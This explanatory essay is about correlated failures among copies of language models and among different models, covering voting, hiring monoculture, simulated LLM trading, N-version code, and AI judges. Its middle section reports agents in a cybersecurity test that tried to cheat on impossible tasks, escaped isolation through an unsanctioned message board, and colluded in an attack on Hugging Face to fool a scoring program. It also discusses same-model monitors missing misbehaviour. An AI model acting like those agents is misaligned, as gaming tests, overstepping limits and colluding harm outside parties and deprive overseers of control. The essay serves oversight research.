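The correlation between copies' errors is the share of the variation in errors that lies between prompts. Training that removes the randomness within prompts therefore pushes the correlation towards 1, even if it also lowers the average error rate.

Checking an answer with several copies of a model helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose three copies answer a question and the majority decides. If each errs 10% of the time independently, the majority is wrong with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%. If the three answers are always identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the extra copies don't help. The table shows two cases in between, also with an average error rate of 10%.

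| Error rate on each prompt | $\rho$ | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 0 | 2.8% |
| 30% on one prompt in three, 0% on the rest | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| 80% on one prompt in eight, 0% on the rest | 0.78 | 11.2% |
| 100% on one prompt in ten, 0% on the rest | 1 | 10% |

In the third row, voting gives a worse result than a single answer because the wrong copies usually outvote the right one on the hard prompts.

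For averages, a general formula converts $n$ correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the average of the answers has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of independent answers would have the same variance if their number were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand copies count as about ten independent ones. Adding more copies cannot raise this effective number above $1/\rho$. The formula describes how steady an average is, not whether it is right, so the vote in the third row can do harm even though its three answers count as slightly more than one independent answer.

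Correlation also changes when failures happen. If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, about ten fail every day. If their failures are perfectly correlated, no copies fail on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is the same, but people can usually cope with ten failures more easily than with a thousand at once. In ordinary use, copies receive different prompts, which makes them less likely to fail together. The danger is greatest when many copies receive the same input, for example because of a news event, a widely shared document or an attack that spreads.

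### A reward that ignores the other copies

A reward model scores each response in isolation, so its score can't depend on what other copies are doing. Christiano pointed out that people's real preferences often depend on this, for example when copies work in parallel so that someone can pick the best result.

Suppose repair method A works on 60% of bugs and method B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell from the bug report which kind of bug it has. A model that always tries A earns the highest reward, because 60% of its responses succeed. But two copies working on the same bug would both try A, so they would still succeed only 60% of the time. If each copy instead independently chose A with probability 60% and B otherwise, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. Each single response would then succeed only 52% of the time, so rewarding single responses favours always trying A, even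 though that is worse for the pair.

Christiano thought that training could still reach a sensible random strategy in the limit, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels. A user can avoid the problem by telling one copy to try A and the other to try B, which solves every bug in this example, but this works only if the model is still steerable.

### A better algorithm and worse hiring

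Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that independent judgements can be worth more than a more accurate shared one. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The two evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people they hire.

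The theorem shows that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm has always hired the second firm's top choice already, so the second firm has to take its next choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, it gets its top choice whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best. The first condition is that, when independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's top choice is better on average than its next choice. The second condition is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

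In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.17 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

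| Firm's choice | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 61.8 each instead of 62.1. The firm that hires first gains about 2 from the switch, and the one that hires second loses almost 3.

The losses in the paper's examples are also modest. In one with three candidates, welfare falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators leaves everyone better off, and sharing an algorithm makes no difference under another standard ranking model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall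 welfare. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which the people hired are worth less to the firms than their wages.

The theorem concerns a shared ranking, which is slightly different from a shared model. If a language model's rankings varied from sample to sample, two firms using it would still get partly independent assessments of the candidates. A narrowed model that returns the same ranking every time removes that independence.

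### Language models as traders

Each firm in the hiring model decides once, but traders in a financial market keep reacting to prices that other traders have moved, so similar behaviour can have larger effects there. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models in two stages.

Researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. Then they measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, whether or not the same developer had made both. The models' scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together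 with whether they shared a developer, explained 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched.

A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the effective-number formula, a large crowd of these models is equivalent to only about two independent traders. The correlation may look worse than it is, because averaging five answers removes much of the randomness that would distinguish single answers, and because the remainder includes sensible reactions to the analysts' views as well as mistakes. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than 21 independent observations would be.

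In the second stage, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who placed random orders, and the price moved with the balance of buying and selling.

When the copies had accurate information, replacing noise traders with them steadily shrank the average gap between price and true value. When all the traders were language models, the gap was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to a given gap.

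The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming the asset's true value was 25% to 30% lower than the traders' information suggested. This time the market got worse as the share of language models grew. With language models alone, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Sonnet, the most capable model in the study's rankings, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

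The experiment clearly shows that copies can change from a benefit to a danger when they all receive the same false information. It gives less support to the claim in the title. Ross and colleagues measured the link between capability and correlation in the first stage but didn't vary the correlation in the market, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from correlation. A varied group of traders might also have believed eight comments that all agreed. The results come from a simplified market with a few runs per setting, and the researchers leave open whether other fields would behave the same way.

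Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, reach a similar limit through theory in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, agents built on the same language model share a risk that adding more agents doesn't reduce. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't prevent irreversible harm. That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that a review can't stop an irreversible action in time, and their numbers are only illustrative. They also show that agents can become correlated without any outside shock if they defer to each other more under stress.

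### Seven hundred agents in one attack

Copies can therefore act alike because they have the same dispositions or because they influence each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls the first problem "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It calls the second "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

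Both seem to have contributed to an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

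Shared dispositions help to explain how the collaboration began. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks had no solution of the intended kind. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to communicate. This happened independently more than once. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Newcomers also understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same model as the senders, or a similar one, and were working on similar tasks.

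The agents also shared a mistake. They soon worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained those answers. They spread this belief by communicating with one another, and did not correct it. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program, so hundreds of them were trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

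Wijk and colleagues conclude that the board "played a critical role". Agents used it to share discoveries and divide the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which would have been pointless for an isolated agent.

The clearest sign of influence is how quickly agents joined. About 20% were taking part before one agent confirmed that it could extract data from Hugging Face. After it shared this result, participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board. If each had decided independently with a 20% chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, give or take nine, so chance can't explain the rise. Communication alone doesn't explain it either, because agents with more varied dispositions might have split after reading the same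 message. Nearly all of these agents joined, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The data cover only agents that used the board, so the two causes can't be measured separately. Those agents were a small minority of the ones OpenAI launched, and many had impossible tasks. Nobody knows how many isolated copies would have attacked Hugging Face after making the same discovery. To find out, researchers could run copies of one model on the same tasks in a closed environment, with and without a way to communicate, and then repeat the test with a mixture of models. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may have made them treat requests on the board as instructions. The investigation didn't compare the research model with its base model, so it provides no direct evidence that mode collapse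 was a cause.

The investigators faced a related problem. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

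A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of cases. An independent checker that misses a tenth of those would let misbehavior through in 1% of all cases, while a checker that accepts whatever the agent accepts would let it through in all 10%.

### The advantages of one model for everyone

Using copies of one model reduces the testing needed, because a test result for one copy holds for every copy used in the same way. Testing ten different models to the same standard takes ten times as many samples.

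A shared model is also easier to correct. One fix reaches every user, whereas ten developers with separate models would each have to check whether their own had the fault. People should also notice a shared fault sooner, because more of them encounter it. But a bad update reaches everyone too, which Nagaraj and Lee treat as another shared shock. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a small share of copies first.

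A single model can also apply one standard to every user, so that two people who ask the same question don't get different treatment by luck. But a mistake in that standard is harder to escape. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about 1 good applicant in 3,000. If they share one narrowed model that always gives the same verdict on an applicant, all five reject 1 in 5. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people.

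Correlation between copies' answers helps with refusing dangerous requests, since a user whom one copy refuses can't get a different answer from another. If each copy instead had an independent 1% chance of complying, someone who tried 100 copies would have a 63% chance of getting at least one to comply. But correlation weakens second opinions and oversight, which work only when one copy can catch another's mistake. Using models from several developers helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

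## Different models that fail in the same way

A company that doesn't want all its AI systems to fail together could use models from several developers. In the studies so far, this reduces shared failures, but the models' failures are still far from independent. Knowing who developed each model is also a poor guide to how different their mistakes are.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose models A and B have error probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ on a given prompt, with averages $m_A$ and $m_B$ over all prompts. If the two models answer separately, both err on a randomly chosen prompt with probability

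$$\mathbb{E}[p_A\, p_B] = m_A m_B + \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$$

For copies of one model, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are equal, so the covariance is the variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ from the previous section. For different models, the covariance can be smaller, or negative if each does well where the other does badly.

To measure whether different models fail in the same way, researchers compare how much their mistakes overlap with the overlap expected from their accuracies. For example, if two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 questions. Counting how often the models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree mostly by being right.

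| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |

These two models are both wrong on the same question three times as often as they would be by chance. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they picked wrong options at random.

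Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both effects in one score, which they call CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example these are 79.2% and 65.3%, so $\kappa$ is 0.40. Independent models score 0, and models that always give the same answer score 1. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options, instead of only its top answer.

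### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers over 350 models and measures how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choices would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where they would give 33%.

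On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Both effects are small compared with the overall rate, so most of the agreement comes from something else. Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between them.

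Some of this agreement doesn't require the models to be deeply similar. Many exam questions have one tempting wrong option that two unrelated students would often both pick.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 employers used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poorly suited to the job.

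When each employer could hire only one person, employers did best with the latest model from each company. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for a shared developer or architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, both on a broad set of academic questions and on reasoning tasks.

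Errors in the answer key could produce part of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and good models answer those questions correctly. If a model scores 90%, three in ten of its supposed mistakes are then correct answers, which other good models will share. If a model scores 40%, at most one in twenty are. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the trend and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest ones, so difficulty is probably not the main cause. However, questions with a wrong key would be among the hardest by their definition.

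However, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest of its twelve models had the most distinctive failures. When the researchers read the faulty programs, they saw that the weaker models shared simple faults that the strongest models avoided, such as using methods too slow for large inputs.

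Nogueira and colleagues recorded which test inputs broke a program, while the leaderboard studies also recorded which wrong answer a model gave. Nogueira and colleagues also discarded programs that failed basic tests, and problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has applied both measures to the same models and tasks. The leaderboard results also come from models now well behind the frontier.

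### How much a vote among different models gains

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. This works best if the versions fail independently. But in a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, so human programmers share blind spots too.

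Nogueira and colleagues tested whether programs written by language models fail independently. Twelve models, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. For each pair of solutions, the researchers compared the number of shared test failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

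They then simulated majority votes. The "share of possible gain" in the table is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement voting would have produced if the models had failed independently.

| Versions in the vote | Share of possible gain, same model | Share of possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Using different models therefore nearly doubled the benefit of voting, but still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt style hardly helped at all. Across all combinations, voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

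The choice of models mattered more than their number. The pair whose failures were least similar, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without it. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the best pair.

The independence baseline probably makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. It treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, so two unrelated programs that both fail a difficult test will seem linked. But the reason for a shared failure doesn't matter to someone who relies on the vote.

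Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same inputs. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake. They used overall totals, such as the size of a grid, where the arrangement of its cells mattered. Test results alone would have made the programs look far more varied than they were.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests produced 429 cases of coincident failure, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Programs written in different languages and by different agents shared failures. Voting among three versions still improved reliability on average, but assuming that the versions fail independently would overstate the benefit.

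### Similar answers and shared failures

Models from different developers give open-ended answers with very similar meanings, a finding researchers have named the "Artificial Hivemind." In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether a simple comparison of meanings also shows which models are likely to fail together. They used 38 models, which form 703 pairs.

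Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. Tieman and Markou measured the distance between two models' answers in two ways. The first, semantic distance, compares meanings with a standard text-embedding model. The second uses file compression. If two texts $x$ and $y$ share patterns, a compressor can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. Writing $C$ for the compressed length, the distance is

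$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

This distance also reflects how often each character appears, which has little to do with how a text is organised. To remove that effect, the researchers scrambled every answer, measured the distances again and subtracted the part of the original distances that the scrambled versions could predict. The remainder reflects the order of the text. They interpret it as a sign of differences in the process that produced the answers, but it could include habits of formatting and phrasing.

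The models then took ten separate tests, answering each question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance using the pair's error rates and, to account for tempting options, how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer.

With the models' accuracy held fixed, semantic distance had a rank correlation of −0.02 with shared wrong answers, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same correlation for compression distance was −0.15, so models whose texts were organised differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes. When the analysis included both measures, the compression figure strengthened to −0.22 and was negative on all ten tests. The corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the smallest compression distance and 0.086 in the fifth with the largest.

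These relationships are too weak to be a good guide for choosing a particular pair of models. A correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks. The stronger figure also comes from separating two measures that are closely correlated with each other (0.79), and without the scrambling step the compression measure had a slight relationship in the wrong direction. Still, the result is a reason not to treat varied answers to open-ended prompts as evidence of independence. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models by compression distance makes a group more reliable.

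### What could make different models alike

Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may learn the same errors before post-training begins. They also use similar post-training methods and sometimes the same datasets. One developer may train on the outputs of another's models, deliberately or because those outputs are now common on the web. Mode collapse is another possible cause of shared failures, and the obvious way to look for it is to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

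In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They also calculated CAPA for a few models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture.

| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
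| Falcon3 and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 and Falcon3 Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All five pairs became more alike after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction data. The base versions were already slightly more alike than expected by chance, which is consistent with shared pretraining data making them similar. But recent web text contains the outputs of other models, so the similarity between base models could also come from training on one another's outputs.

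The table can't show how much of the increase comes from models learning to prefer the same answers, because CAPA is calculated from probabilities and post-training sharpens them. Suppose two models favour the same option on every question, and that option is correct 80% of the time. If each model gives its favourite a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each, CAPA is 0.21. If post-training moves all the probability to the favourite, CAPA rises to 1, even though the models already favoured the same options. The increase still matters to users, because the two models now give the same wrong answers in every sample.

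Mode collapse can therefore turn a hidden similarity into identical behaviour. A shared flaw in the reward has the same effect. Suppose one base model gives a certain poor answer 20% of the time and another gives it 40%, so both give it in 8% of cases. If both developers' reward models overrate that answer by 0.5, the tilted distribution at $\beta = 10$ raises these rates to 97% and 99%, and both models give it in 96% of cases.

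Collapse can also make models less alike. If the two reward models overrated different answers, stronger training would push the language models further apart. Something like this happened in Ansari's random-number tests, where Gemma 3 4B settled on 17 and Qwen3 1.7B on 15. Narrowing within each model makes different models agree only if they also have something in common for training to amplify.

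The existing evidence can't separate these causes. The table covers only four models from three families, and accuracy may have changed along with similarity. Using top answers alone, Goel and colleagues confirmed the trend with accuracy, but they reported the comparison of base and tuned models only with probabilities. Neither Nogueira and colleagues nor Tieman and Markou compared models with their base versions. A better test would follow several developers' models through each stage of post-training, compare them at equal accuracy, and report top answers and sampled answers separately. To isolate the effect of shared data, researchers would have to train models from scratch with different amounts of overlap, which is feasible only for small models.

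### Using one model to check another

A model that checks another's answers tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This held after accounting for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

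Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. A ranking of models by an AI judge can therefore depend on the choice of judge, even if the judge comes from a company whose models aren't being ranked.

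Shared mistakes may also limit what one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved most on tasks where the pair's mistakes had been least alike. Differences in accuracy explained part of this pattern, and the correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after accounting for them. They caution that none of their results prove that similarity is the cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

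### Auditing independence

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems and must be measured directly. Standards for software checking usually require the checker to come from a separate organisation. But two organisations can satisfy that rule while using the same model, or models trained on the same public code.

Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source:

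$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the builder's flaws}}{\text{miss rate on other flaws}}$$

This $\rho$ is a ratio, not the correlation between copies in the previous section. A value of 1 means independence. Suppose a builder introduces a security flaw in 5% of programs, and the checker misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the builder's. Then $\rho$ is 3, and 1.5% of programs pass the check with a flaw, compared with the 0.5% that a test with planted flaws would suggest.

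The two sets of flaws have to be equally hard to find, or the ratio will measure difficulty instead of similarity. Auditors could reduce this problem by taking the comparison flaws from several other models' work and matching them by type. They should also hide from the checker who wrote each program and the builder's assessment of its own work. Ghanem notes that even a human reviewer loses independence by reading the machine's verdict first.

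Screening that takes less work can come first. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already have the data to publish error correlations for every pair of models they list. Tieman and Markou's measure requires only text samples, so outsiders could apply it to commercial models whose weights are private.

If a pair of models is too similar, a different kind of check may help more than a third language model. A program that searches code for known faults, or a formal proof that the code meets its specification, doesn't depend on the text the builder was trained on. These methods catch only certain kinds of fault, and they can't show whether the specification itself is right.

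All the measurements so far concern ordinary mistakes on tasks with known answers. They don't show whether different models would misbehave in the same situations, or overlook the same misbehaviour in each other. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all 19 unsanctioned actions came from two of the seven models, so models can behave quite differently. Anyone who plans to have one model supervise another should therefore measure $\rho$ on recorded misbehaviour as well as on coding errors, and measure it again whenever either model changes.
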